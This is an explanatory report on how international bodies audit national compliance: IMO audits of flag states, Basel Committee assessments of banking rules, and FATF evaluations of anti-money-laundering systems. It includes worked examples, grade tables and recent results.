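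Some treaty provisions require an arrangement "to the satisfaction of the Administration" (the government of the flag state) instead of setting a numerical minimum. This wording allows for unusual ships and new technology, and it lets states adopt a rule without agreeing on a number.

A treaty might require ships to carry a back-up pump of sufficient power, to the satisfaction of the Administration. One state might accept a pump that takes ten hours to empty a flooded compartment, while another insists on two hours. An auditor can check whether each government has decided what it will accept, written this down and told its surveyors. The auditor cannot record a finding that ten hours is too long, because the treaty sets no figure. Both states could get a clean result on this point, although the second state's ships would be much safer in a flood.

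Flag states cover these provisions in their own guidance. The Cayman Islands, for example, has a separate notice on arrangements that must be to its satisfaction, which recognized organizations must read together with its general instructions. A surveyor who works for several flags may have to apply different limits to similar ships. Owners can choose where to register, so a government that interprets the treaties leniently might attract ships from stricter ones while still complying fully.

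InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments, 12th Session (III 12)* (2026), a report by the ship managers' trade association, describes a group that the sub-committee set up to compile a comprehensive list of these provisions and write guidance on them. The group is to report to the next session, in 2027. The list should at least show how much of the shared standard contains no common measure. Auditors could compare national practice with the guidance, but a departure from it would not be a finding unless IMO made the guidance mandatory.

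At the same meeting, the International Union of Marine Insurance and other bodies asked whether auditors could apply the requirements on port inspectors' qualifications and supervision more consistently. The sub-committee decided not to change the audit framework, standard or guidance for now, and recommended more training and technical cooperation.

### The rules for the second cycle

The first cycle ended in June 2026, six months later than planned. By then, IMO had audited 168 states, 94% of its members, which leaves about ten without an audit. The consolidated reports up to 2022 include only one audit from 2020 and two from 2021, probably because of the pandemic.

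The second audit cycle starts in July 2027 and may last up to nine years. To reach every member in that time, IMO will need to do about 20 audits a year, compared with about 16 in the first cycle. Governments nominate the auditors, so IMO cannot increase their number on its own.

The new rules bring in continuous monitoring, as ICAO did in 2013. States will keep an up-to-date online record of their laws, organisation and progress on corrective actions. IMO is to verify this information and use it to decide when to audit each state and what to examine.

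The new scheduling rules take only limited account of risk, although IMO describes the new approach as more risk-based. IMO will first group states by the date of their previous audit, with each group small enough to audit within two years. Within a group, the states with the most unresolved findings and observations will go first. A state with a very poor record may therefore wait for years if its last audit came late in the first cycle. IMO's order also ignores fleet size, whereas ICAO considers how much aviation a state has. A register with thousands of ships therefore has the same priority as one with ten if they are in the same group and have equal numbers of unresolved items.

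States with better results can have a shorter audit. IMO will calculate three percentages for each state:

- C, the share of planned corrective actions that the state has completed
- G, the share of applicable treaty obligations for which its information indicates compliance
- Q, the share of applicable questionnaire answers that indicate compliance.

A state qualifies for a limited audit if its scores for corrective actions completed, obligations and the questionnaire average at least 70%. Suppose Northland has completed only 40% of its corrective actions but scores 85% on its obligations and 90% on the questionnaire. Its average is about 72%, so it qualifies, mostly because of information it supplied itself.

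IMO has limited the damage this could do. The auditors always examine the common areas, including legislation, and they cannot leave out a section of the III Code that has an unresolved finding or observation, so they would still check Northland's known problems. They could more easily miss new ones. If Northland's accident investigators passed the last audit but have since resigned, and Northland doesn't mention this in its answers, the auditors may skip the section on accident investigation. The team leader can widen a limited audit during the visit only if the state agrees.

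### Who may read the reports

In the first cycle, each government could appoint one person with full access to other states' audit reports, including executive summaries, corrective action plans and comments on progress. For the second cycle, IMO specifies that all members will also receive the final and follow-up reports, though the audited state can have sensitive or classified information removed first.

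The public can see these documents only if the state consents. A state is supposed to decide before the audit, which in principle stops it from publishing only a good report. But the model memorandum also lets it release only some of the reports or authorise publication through a separate process, so it may still be able to withhold a bad one. IMO publishes the consolidated reports, but they are anonymous, so readers can learn that enforcement is a common weakness but not which countries fail to enforce the rules.

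The main exception will be the new public graphic of each state's implementation, which needs no consent. Audit reports will now contain a percentage of effective implementation, similar to ICAO's score, and the graphic will probably be based on it. Researchers could then compare the results with ship detentions and casualties, but they could not tell from a single percentage whether a state had lost points for poor ship surveys or badly maintained lighthouses.

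## How are national banking rules assessed, and what has been found?

No treaty obliges states to apply the Basel standards, whereas a shipping convention binds the states that join it. The Basel Committee's members agree on minimum requirements for large international banks and undertake to put them into national law, and leaders of the G20 group of large economies have endorsed the results. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, reports that after the Committee criticised EU law that year, leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament replied that it could not modify decisions that European institutions had taken democratically. They were legally right, since a parliament can still pass rules that differ from the standards.

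### One bank's capital ratio

The best-known Basel standard concerns capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Most of it comes from shareholders.

Suppose a bank has lent $50 billion to businesses and $100 billion to home buyers, and owns $20 billion of government bonds. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, say 100% for the business loans, 50% for the mortgages and 0% for the bonds. The bank's risk-weighted assets are then 50 + 50 + 0 = $100 billion. If it has $12 billion of capital, its ratio is:

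capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets = 12 ÷ 100 = 12%

A regulator can weaken this requirement without changing the minimum ratio, by letting banks count more items as capital or by lowering the weight on some assets. Either change raises a bank's reported ratio without making the bank safer. Large banks may also estimate many of the risks with their own models, so much of the Basel text sets conditions on those models, and a national rule can omit some of these conditions.

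### The assessment programme

The Committee started its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012, when members were writing the reforms that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis into law. The programme uses members' own reports to track whether each has adopted each standard on time. A rule adopted on time can still differ from the standard, so teams of officials from other members also carry out jurisdictional assessments, which compare the national rules with the Basel text. The Committee also studies outcomes when it sees a need, as in two 2013 reports on how banks calculate risk weights.

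A jurisdictional assessment takes about a year. The state first compares its own rules with the standard. The team leader, usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank, then agrees with the state on the scope, the timetable and the sample of banks. A team assessing the newest capital rules will normally have six assessors besides the leader. The team that assessed the United Kingdom in 2025 had a leader from the Bank of Japan and experts from South Africa, Hong Kong, Singapore and Sweden.

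Two assessors cover each topic. One marks every national provision that does not clearly comply, and the other removes differences in wording that would have no practical effect. The team then asks the national authorities for explanations or data on the remaining items. It may then visit the country, and can also talk to the finance ministry, rating agencies and banks.

Assessors count only rules that bind banks in law or in practice. Their criteria include whether a document is public, whether banks and supervisors treat it as binding, and whether a court would probably uphold it. In 2014, they excluded US agencies' work programmes for bank examiners, which contained some Basel requirements but were generally not published. American banks may well have faced those requirements at every examination, but outsiders could not confirm this from the rules.

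The assessors ignore any rule that the state has not made final by the cut-off date, about three months before publication. This gives a government a reason to amend a weak rule during the assessment. A state can ask for more time if a binding amendment would make a real difference, but the extension should not normally exceed three months.

A separate review team of three or four people then checks whether the grades are in proportion to the deviations. The full Committee meets to approve the report by consensus. The assessed member may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. The published report includes the member's reply.

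### Rules and supervision

These assessments cover only a country's rules, not how its supervisors apply them, whether banks obey them, or whether banks hold enough capital for the risks they run.

Bruegel made the same point in 2014, noting that weak capacity or governance can prevent proper implementation in rich countries as well as emerging markets. It added that compliant rules at least make proper enforcement much easier. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine supervision in a different programme, the Financial Sector Assessment Program, using a separate Basel text, the *Core principles for effective banking supervision*. A reader needs the reports of both programmes to learn about both rules and practice.

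### How assessors measure materiality

To measure materiality, assessors work out how far each sampled bank's ratio would change if the national rule matched the standard.

Suppose the bank described above is the largest in Northland, the invented country from earlier examples, and a clause in Northland's rules weights business loans at 80% instead of 100%. The bank's risk-weighted assets fall to 40 + 50 = $90 billion, and its reported ratio rises by 1.3 percentage points to 12 ÷ 90 = 13.3%. The bank could instead keep its ratio at 12% with only $10.8 billion of capital and pay the other $1.2 billion to its shareholders, which a foreign competitor under the full standard could not do. If the clause adds 0.4 and 0.1 points at the other two banks in the sample, the average effect is 0.6 points.

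Northland has also left out an entire Basel provision on securities backed by loans to shipowners. No bank in the country holds these securities, so the omission does not change any ratio, and it counts for less in the assessment than the one altered number for business loans.

The assessors still have to report the missing provision and consider whether there is a reasonable chance of it becoming important within the next three years, under what realistic circumstances, and for which banks. For example, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States found that American rules treated banks' insurance subsidiaries more leniently than the standard. The effect was small because the net assets of these subsidiaries averaged less than 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the ten largest bank groups. The assessors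 nevertheless thought the deviation could become material if a large bank bought a large insurer, as had happened before.

Assessors use their judgment when the effect of a deviation can't be calculated, as with a missing requirement on how a bank's management should control its risk models. They consider how many banks and how much of their business the gap affects, whether the provision is wholly or partly missing, and how much doubt the gap casts on the reported ratios. If they are unsure, they are supposed to take the cautious view.

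The Committee sets no fixed figure above which an effect is material, but its recent reports give an idea of where assessors draw the line. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel NSFR regulations* (2025) covers the UK's version of the net stable funding ratio (NSFR). This ratio is meant to stop banks from relying too heavily on money that lenders can withdraw at short notice:

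NSFR = stable funding a bank has ÷ stable funding it needs

The ratio must be at least 100%. Each asset has a factor, which is the share of its value that the bank must cover with stable funding. A $100 loan needs $15 of stable funding under a 15% factor and $5 under a 5% factor. The assessors used data from six banks that hold about 66% of the country's bank assets. The effects below are in percentage points of the ratio.

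| Asset | Basel factor | UK factor | Average effect | Worst-affected bank | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans under six months to financial firms, secured on less liquid securities | 15% | 5% | 2.7 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Loans under six months to financial firms, secured on the most liquid securities | 10% | 0% | 2.0 | 7.4 | Yes |
| The most liquid securities, such as government bonds | 5% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
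| Trade finance under six months | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Other loans under six months to financial firms | 15% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| A bank's own long-dated securitisations | 85% | 65% | 0 | 0 | No |

An average effect of half a point was therefore material in this case, but one of 0.2 points was not. The averages also hide large differences between banks. The first deviation in the table raised one bank's ratio by 10.4 points and the next bank's by 3.4.

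The calculations depend on data, much of which comes from the authorities under assessment. The UK regulator, for example, did not collect figures on a category of deposits that its rules define more broadly than the standard does. The assessors asked some of the banks, concluded that the amounts were negligible and judged the deviation not material. In the US assessment, the agencies calculated the effects themselves, typically with data from nine banks that they had selected for each finding. Assessors can question these figures and put the burden of proof on the state, but they lack a national supervisor's access to banks' accounts.

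### The four grades

Assessors grade national rules against each component of a standard and then against the standard as a whole, based on how much the deviations together affect financial stability or fair competition between international banks.

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
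| Non-compliant | Severe, or the state has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Committee renamed it for clarity. The old name sounded worse than "non-compliant", although it was one grade better, and the Committee had to explain the order in its press releases.

The definitions of the grades have also changed. Under the 2018 handbook, failing to meet key provisions was enough for a state to get the third grade. The current definitions of the top three grades mention only effects, so a state could now miss an important provision and still get a good grade if the omission made little difference to its banks.

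Assessors should normally set the overall grade no more than one step above the worst component grade, rather than averaging the components, and explain any exception. They first add up the effects they can calculate, then consider the others, which can lower the grade but never raise it.

### The European Union and the United States in 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published its assessments of the capital rules in the two largest Western banking markets. It rated the European Union materially non-compliant overall (*Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, 2014) and the United States largely compliant.

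The EU got the lowest grade, non-compliant, for its rules on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a financial contract will fail to pay. A derivative, such as a contract that fixes a future exchange rate, loses value when the other party becomes less creditworthy, even if that party never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this loss, known as the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). EU law exempted certain contracts with public bodies and non-financial companies from this requirement.

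The EU's rules for banks that use their own models for credit risk were materially non-compliant. As Bruegel explains, EU law gave banks more room than Basel did to apply a zero weight to public debt, and it reduced the weights on loans to small and medium-sized companies. These clauses work like Northland's reduced weight for business loans.

Bruegel concluded that EU banks' reported capital ratios were higher than they would have been under the full standard, that the difference varied from bank to bank, and that investors could not tell how large it was. A later European Banking Authority study estimated that keeping the exemption for corporate derivatives would save EU banks €18.2 billion of capital, according to the Risk.net article *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn*. Adopting the final Basel III rules in full would have required an additional €135.1 billion.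 These figures refer to the revised standard, so they do not measure what the exemption was worth in 2014.

The EU's departures from Basel look smaller when measured against banks' total capital requirements. In a more recent paper, the European Central Bank (ECB) finds that deviations and stricter-than-Basel rules have a fairly limited effect on that total. It also rejects the claim that EU requirements are stricter than Basel across the board. Even if the overall effect is small, it could be large at a few banks that trade many derivatives.

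The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) pointed out that the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. Bruegel answered that the EU could have applied the contested clauses only to small and medium-sized banks, and the Basel Committee would then have had no complaint.

One of the two low American grades concerned securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell as securities. The Basel standard used credit agencies' ratings to set the weights, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred American banking rules from relying on them, so the US agencies wrote a formula instead. For some large banks, the formula produced materially lower risk-weighted assets than the standard. The agencies replied that the formula required more capital on average. Both can be true, since a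 formula can be stricter for most banks and much more lenient for a few.

The other low grade was for the standard method of calculating market risk, the risk of losses on assets that banks trade. Basel had a temporary rule for securitisations that banks hold for trading. The US agencies kept it after it expired because they expected the Committee to revise the whole standard soon. This materially affected the ratios of a few large banks.

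Seven of the 15 large American banks were also waiting for permission to use the advanced methods. Until they got it, their ratios included no separate charge for operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud or system failures. The assessors complained that the wait could be long and that, in the meantime, the ratios were not comparable with those of banks abroad.

The overall grade depends little on how many components received each grade, as the counts show. The table uses the current name for the third grade.

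| Assessment | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially non-compliant | Non-compliant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, capital, 2014 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Partially non-compliant |
| US, capital, 2014 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Largely compliant |
| UK, stable funding, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Largely compliant |

The EU had more compliant components than the United States but a lower overall grade, because its worst component was graded lower. In all three cases the overall grade was one step above the grade of the worst component, which is the highest the guidance normally allows.

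Judgment can change a grade too. In a preliminary assessment in 2012, the Committee found the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant. Two years later it graded this component largely compliant, although several of the departures remained. Bruegel attributes this to EU negotiators convincing the assessors that the effect was smaller than they first thought.

### Results elsewhere, and the United Kingdom in 2025

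By the end of 2014 the Committee had also assessed the capital rules of Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada, and had given all seven the top grade, compliant. Of the nine jurisdictions assessed, only the EU and the United States fell short of that grade, but they were home to most of the banks for which the standard mattered most. Of the 30 banks that regulators then classed as most important to the world's financial system, 14 had their headquarters in the EU and eight in the United States.

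The Committee has since assessed nearly all its members on four standards: capital, stable funding, large exposures (how much a bank may have at stake with one borrower) and liquidity coverage (whether a bank could survive a short period of heavy withdrawals). *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, the Committee's list of all the reports, shows only one assessment of Russia, which covered its capital rules in 2016, and no separate assessment of the UK's capital rules, which the Committee examined as part of the EU's in 2014.

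Grades from the same round can be many years apart. Saudi Arabia's stable funding report dates from September 2018 and the UK's from December 2025. The American grade for capital is still based on a 2014 assessment.

On 3 December 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) completed the round by announcing that the UK was largely compliant with both the stable funding and the large exposures standards. The assessors made 14 findings on the amount of stable funding that banks need. Five were material and one was potentially material, and together they lowered the grade for this component to partially non-compliant. The UK regulator defended its choices, partly by arguing that other major jurisdictions had made similar ones.

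The UK had also introduced its stable funding rules almost four years late, in January 2022. The assessors recorded the delay as an observation, so it did not count against the grade.

### The final Basel III rules

In the last quarter of 2025, the Committee began to assess the final part of Basel III, which it published between 2017 and 2020. These rules revise how banks calculate risk-weighted assets and update the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them by risk. The handbook's timetable is about a year, so the first reports would appear around the end of 2026.

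The new rules include an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirements. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the Committee's standard method. The floor complicates the materiality test, because two deviations that have no effect separately can have one together.

Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of $80 billion, and Northland's version of the standard method gives $100 billion. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, or $72.5 billion, so it has no effect. Two lenient clauses in Northland's version each lower the standard figure by $8 billion. Correcting one would raise the floor to 72.5% of $108 billion, or $78.3 billion, which is still below $80 billion. Correcting both would raise it to 72.5% of $116 billion, or $84.1 billion, and the bank would have to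 use that higher figure. Assessors who tested the clauses separately would find no effect, so for the overall grade the Committee has them remove all the deviations at once.

Adoption is uneven. The Committee originally wanted members to apply the rules from January 2022, but it allowed another year because of the pandemic, and five more years to phase in some elements. By May 2025, about 70% of member jurisdictions had applied the rules or were about to, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

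The EU published its law in June 2024, as the accounting firm PwC notes. Most of it has applied since January 2025, but the EU postponed the part on market risk. The United States had published proposals but had not put the rules into effect when A&O Shearman reviewed the outlook for 2026. The UK delayed its start date from January 2026 to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

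The Committee has set 1 January 2028 as the test date for the rules on risk-weighted assets. If a state allows its banks a longer transition than Basel does, the assessors will treat the extra time as a deviation and measure its effect as of that date. If a state has not published final rules for every applicable component by then, the Committee will automatically list it as non-compliant. Once the state publishes them, the Committee will change the grade to "to be determined" until it completes an assessment.

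## How are controls on money laundering evaluated, and what has been found?

Like the Basel Committee, the FATF examines a country's rules, but it also examines how police, prosecutors, supervisors and banks apply them. It focuses mainly on money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. A drug trafficker might pay cash into a restaurant's bank account as if customers had spent it there, or buy a flat through a company that hides the owner's name.

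### Forty Recommendations and no treaty

The shared standard is a list of 40 Recommendations, under which countries should make money laundering a crime, freeze and confiscate criminal profits, and help foreign investigators. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Similar duties apply to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and some other businesses outside finance. Two Recommendations concern beneficial owners, the real people who own or control a company or trust. The authorities must be able to identify these owners.

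No treaty requires countries to follow the Recommendations. The FATF has only 38 member countries and territories (FATF, 2026), including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members. The FATF admits only countries that matter strategically to the world's financial system, and in 2022 its members produced about 85% of global GDP.

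Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, which apply the same standard to their members. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026), this network covers 205 jurisdictions, and each has promised "at the highest political level" to implement the Recommendations. The grey list gives governments a strong reason to keep that promise.

The regional bodies do many of the evaluations. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body, evaluated Latvia and Serbia in the current round, and the FATF evaluated Malaysia jointly with the Asia/Pacific Group. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank can also lead an evaluation, as the IMF did for Austria, according to FATF (2026).

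### From the country's risks to the published report

The FATF calls the process a mutual evaluation because officials from other countries carry it out. To understand the country's risks, the assessors first ask which crimes produce the most money, which terrorist groups raise funds there, how much money crosses the border and how far people rely on cash. They start from the government's risk assessment but must not accept it uncritically. If the assessors and the government cannot agree on the main risks, the assessors use their own view and explain the disagreement in the report.

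The assessors then rate each part of the financial sector, and each other type of business that the rules cover, as highly, moderately or less important. They consider its size, its types of customers, how much foreign business it does and the risk of crime. A small group of company-formation agents may therefore be rated highly important if foreign criminals use them to hide money.

Assessors also consider conditions that the financial authorities do not control, such as political stability, corruption and the independence of the courts. A country with slow, corrupt courts will probably convict few launderers, however good its detectives are. Assessors can cite the courts as a reason for the poor result, but FATF does not let them excuse it, because it judges all countries by the same standard.

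The assessors next do a desk review, comparing the country's laws and regulations with the Recommendations. They then visit the country to question officials and private firms about what happens in practice. The visit to the United States lasted from 9 to 27 March 2026.

The assessors judge the measures in place at the time of the visit. In the US evaluation, they counted an interim exemption, dating from March 2025, that spared American companies from reporting their owners. The US Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Pycraft (2026) points out in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a commentary by a writer on offshore finance, that this change came too late to affect the ratings, so the assessors recorded it in a footnote.

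The draft report goes to the plenary, the decision-making meeting of FATF members, which regional bodies and observers also attend. The plenary debates and adopts the report. The wider network then reviews its quality and consistency before the FATF publishes it, as FATF (2026) described when it adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye. The plenary adopted the United States report in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December 2026, eight months after the visit.

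After publication, the country reports on its progress. The FATF puts countries with weaker results, including the United States, into enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two follow-up tracks. Enhanced follow-up is separate from the grey list.

### Two sets of ratings

Every country receives 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation, and 11 for effectiveness, one for each "immediate outcome" that a good national system should achieve. One such outcome is that the authorities confiscate the proceeds of crime.

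| Technical compliance | Shortcomings in the law | Effectiveness | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

The FATF normally treats the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory. A rating of "moderate" effectiveness means that the country achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements.

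A country has to prove that its system is effective, so assessors have little reason to give it a good rating if its police confiscate large sums but keep no record of them. The country also has to justify any deliberate departure from the standard. In their report on the United States, the assessors criticised the ownership exemption partly because the government "did not demonstrate" that the narrower reporting duty still matched the risks. They did not have to show how much laundering the exemption had caused.

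### How assessors rate supervision

The methodology divides each outcome into "core issues", the questions that assessors must answer before they choose a rating. For supervision, the 2013 edition had six. In plain words, it asked how well supervisors:

- keep criminals from owning or running financial firms
- understand which firms and sectors carry the greatest risk
- inspect firms according to that risk
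- make firms correct their faults, and punish them where necessary
- improve the way firms behave
- explain to firms what the law requires of them.

Suppose that assessors visit Northland, the invented country from earlier sections, which has 20 banks and 300 money-transfer shops. The financial supervisor gives them files showing that it has refused licences to three applicants with criminal records, inspects every bank once every two years, and has fined four banks. Later inspections show that all four now check their customers properly. The supervisor therefore has good evidence on most of the core issues for banks.

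The files on the money-transfer shops contain much less. The supervisor has visited 15 of the 300 shops in five years. Police records show that drug gangs send most of their profits abroad through these shops, so the assessors class the shops as highly important, although they handle far less money than the banks. The assessors conclude that Northland achieves the outcome only to some extent, and rate it moderate.

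The assessors could give Northland a better rating on the same files, with the same number of inspections, if its risks were different. If the shops mainly sent migrants' wages home and the police had found no gangs using them, the assessors might class the shops as less important and rate Northland's supervision as substantial.

The assessors reach the rating by judgment. They have no formula like ICAO's percentage and cannot recalculate a ratio as Basel assessors do, but they must explain in the report how they weighted each sector and why.

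### Results of the fourth round

The fourth round of evaluations began in 2013. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) summarised results for the first 120 countries and put satisfactory technical compliance at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. The 76% is probably an average across the Recommendations, because very few countries satisfy all 40.

Results in practice were much worse, except on one outcome among the FATF's own members.

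| Area | Countries with substantial or high effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Understanding and responding to risk: FATF members | over 80% |
| Understanding and responding to risk: other countries | 19% |
| Supervision | 10% |
| Ownership of companies and trusts | 9% |
| Preventive measures by banks and other firms | 3% |

Ownership gives the most direct comparison between laws and results. About 52% of countries had adequate laws on ownership, but only 9% were effective. So at most about one in six countries with adequate laws was achieving the intended result.

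Criminal justice outcomes were also weak. Most countries had set up the necessary bodies, including a financial intelligence unit, which receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions. But most of these countries still rarely investigated or prosecuted money laundering, especially in complex or cross-border cases, and governments recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal profits.

Large international banks generally understood their risks, but small financial firms, estate agents, lawyers and accountants often did not. So the low figure for preventive measures includes countries whose big banks performed fairly well.

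The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between laws and results. The FATF updated the technical ratings when a country improved its laws after an evaluation, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. If assessors visited a country in 2015, and by 2020 it had passed a better law and doubled its inspections, the 2022 figures would reflect only the law. But this can hardly explain results as low as 3% or 10%.

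The FATF gives two explanations. Some governments had assessed their risks only recently and had not had time to act on them. Many others took a "tick box" approach, passing laws without paying much attention to results.

### What the 2022 methodology changed

The FATF adopted a new methodology in 2022 and started its fifth round of evaluations in 2024. The regional bodies join the fifth round as they finish the fourth. The new round should take six years, while earlier ones took ten on average, so ratings should not become as old as before. Between December 2025 and 1 December 2026, the FATF published reports on at least eight of its 38 members. It needs to publish six or seven a year to finish on time.

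The order of evaluations has also changed. Under the current procedures, which FATF (2022) has since amended, the order depends on the time since a country's last evaluation, its level of risk, and the size of its economy and financial sector.

Assessors now concentrate more on the greatest risks. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that countries should not focus only on areas where investigations and convictions are easier to obtain. For example, convicting a hundred street dealers for banking their own drug money would count for little if the country's main problem was money from foreign corruption in its property market.

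Two of the 11 outcomes have also changed. In the fourth round, one outcome covered all supervision and another covered preventive measures by all types of firm. Now one outcome covers both supervision and preventive measures for financial and cryptocurrency firms, and the other covers both for lawyers, estate agents and other businesses outside finance. This makes it easier to see which sector is weak, but the new ratings for these outcomes are not comparable with the old ones.

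The most practical change is the roadmap, which gives each country that needs one a list of "key recommended actions" to complete within three years. The United States, for example, must ensure that its federal authorities can get accurate and timely information on who owns American companies, and must remove the exemption for American owners from its reporting rules. A country that fails to act in time automatically faces further measures, which may include a public statement of the FATF's concerns.

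### Fifth-round ratings so far

The table counts the satisfactory ratings of nine countries. A rating is satisfactory if the country is compliant or largely compliant with a Recommendation, or if its effectiveness on an outcome is substantial or high. The totals for seven countries come from the ratings FATF (2026) had listed by 26 May. Türkiye's come from Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*, and the United States' come from Pycraft.

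| Country | Evaluated by | Recommendations (of 40) | Outcomes (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | MONEYVAL | 39 | 10 |
| United States | FATF and two regional bodies | 30 | 9 |
| Italy | FATF | 36 | 8 |
| Singapore | FATF and Asia/Pacific Group | 38 | 7 |
| Serbia | MONEYVAL | 36 | 7 |
| Malaysia | FATF and Asia/Pacific Group | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | FATF, led by the IMF | 39 | 3 |
| Türkiye | FATF | 38 | 3 |
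| Belgium | FATF | 33 | 2 |

In this small group of nine countries, those with more complete laws did not achieve better results. Malaysia satisfied every Recommendation but did well on only six outcomes. Austria fell short on one Recommendation and did well on three outcomes. The United States had the weakest laws but the second-best results.

The same pattern appears within a single subject, confiscation. Serbia's laws on confiscation were only partially compliant, yet the assessors rated its results substantial. Austria, Belgium and Malaysia had largely compliant laws but only moderate results. An audit of the laws alone would have ranked Serbia below the other three.

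The nine countries did well on 55 of their 99 outcomes, or 56%, far above most of the fourth-round figures. But seven of the nine are FATF members, and in the fourth round members did much better than other countries at understanding risk, so the figure is poor evidence of a worldwide improvement.

The FATF's own list gives the ratings outcome by outcome for its seven countries, which do not include Türkiye or the United States.

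| Outcome | Countries rated substantial or high (of 7) |
|---|---|
| 1. Understanding risks and coordinating policy | 5 |
| 2. International cooperation | 4 |
| 3. Financial firms and their supervision | 6 |
| 4. Businesses outside finance and their supervision | 1 |
| 5. Ownership of companies and trusts | 3 |
| 6. Use of financial intelligence | 5 |
| 7. Investigation and prosecution of money laundering | 3 |
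| 8. Confiscation | 4 |
| 9. Investigation and prosecution of terrorist financing | 6 |
| 10. Stopping terrorists from raising and moving money | 2 |
| 11. Stopping the financing of weapons proliferation | 4 |

Six of the seven countries did well at supervising financial firms, but only Singapore did well at supervising lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses. Belgium was the only country rated moderate for both. Much of the problem with supervision therefore lies outside finance, at least in these countries. The fourth round could not show this because it gave supervision a single rating.

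The United States received a low rating for businesses outside finance. American lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents do not have comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering.

Its other low rating was for ownership, which had also been rated low in 2016. Congress had tried to fix the problem with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts that companies had to start reporting their owners to the Treasury in January 2024, and that the Treasury then exempted domestic companies. According to Pycraft, the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, while the assessors expected the narrower one to cover about 11,667 foreign companies a year.

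In complex cases, American investigators can still find out who owns a company, which helps explain why the country did well on financial intelligence and law enforcement. But the information is scattered and often slow to obtain, so the authorities cannot search systematically for companies that criminals are using.

Canada's report was published in September 2026. Bronskill (2026), in *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases*, writes that the country is making progress but could investigate and prosecute more complex cases. Four of the seven countries in the FATF's list, including Austria and Singapore, also had only moderate ratings for investigation and prosecution.

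Each country receives 51 ratings, so most governments can find a favourable result to publicise. The US Treasury announced in November that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The report appeared a month later and included two low ratings. Türkiye's finance ministry said the country's results confirmed that it had no strategic deficiencies. Türkiye had satisfied 38 Recommendations, but it needed major improvements on eight of the 11 outcomes.

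### Do different assessors judge alike?

Critics often object that the effectiveness ratings depend too much on who the assessors are. A country's effectiveness is rated "substantial" if it achieves an outcome "to a large extent" and "moderate" if it does so "to some extent". Two careful teams could easily disagree about which phrase fits a country like Northland, where banks are well supervised but money-transfer shops are neglected.

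Most results depend on the boundary between substantial and moderate. The seven countries in the FATF's list have 77 effectiveness ratings between them, of which six are high, 37 substantial, 34 moderate and none low. If another team drew the line slightly higher or lower, a country's total could change a good deal without any change in the country.

The ratings also differ between evaluating bodies. Latvia and Serbia, which MONEYVAL evaluated, did well on an average of 8.5 outcomes. The seven countries that the FATF evaluated, alone or with partners, averaged 5.4. Latvia received five of the six high ratings in the FATF's list. Two countries are too few to tell whether MONEYVAL is more generous or Latvia has a very good system.

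In the fourth round, the difference on understanding risk went the other way, with far better ratings for FATF members than for countries in the regional bodies. This does not suggest that the regional bodies were lenient, but they may still have been, because FATF members are richer on average and have larger administrations, which could explain their better ratings. Consistency could be measured directly by having two teams evaluate the same country separately and comparing their ratings, but a mutual evaluation has only one team.

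Some differences in ratings are intentional, because assessors weight each sector by its importance and risk. The same inspection record can therefore deserve different ratings in different countries, as Northland's did when its risks changed. Weighting makes the evaluation more relevant to each country but makes inconsistency harder to detect. If two countries with similar records receive different ratings, an outsider has to read both reports closely to see whether their risks justify the difference.

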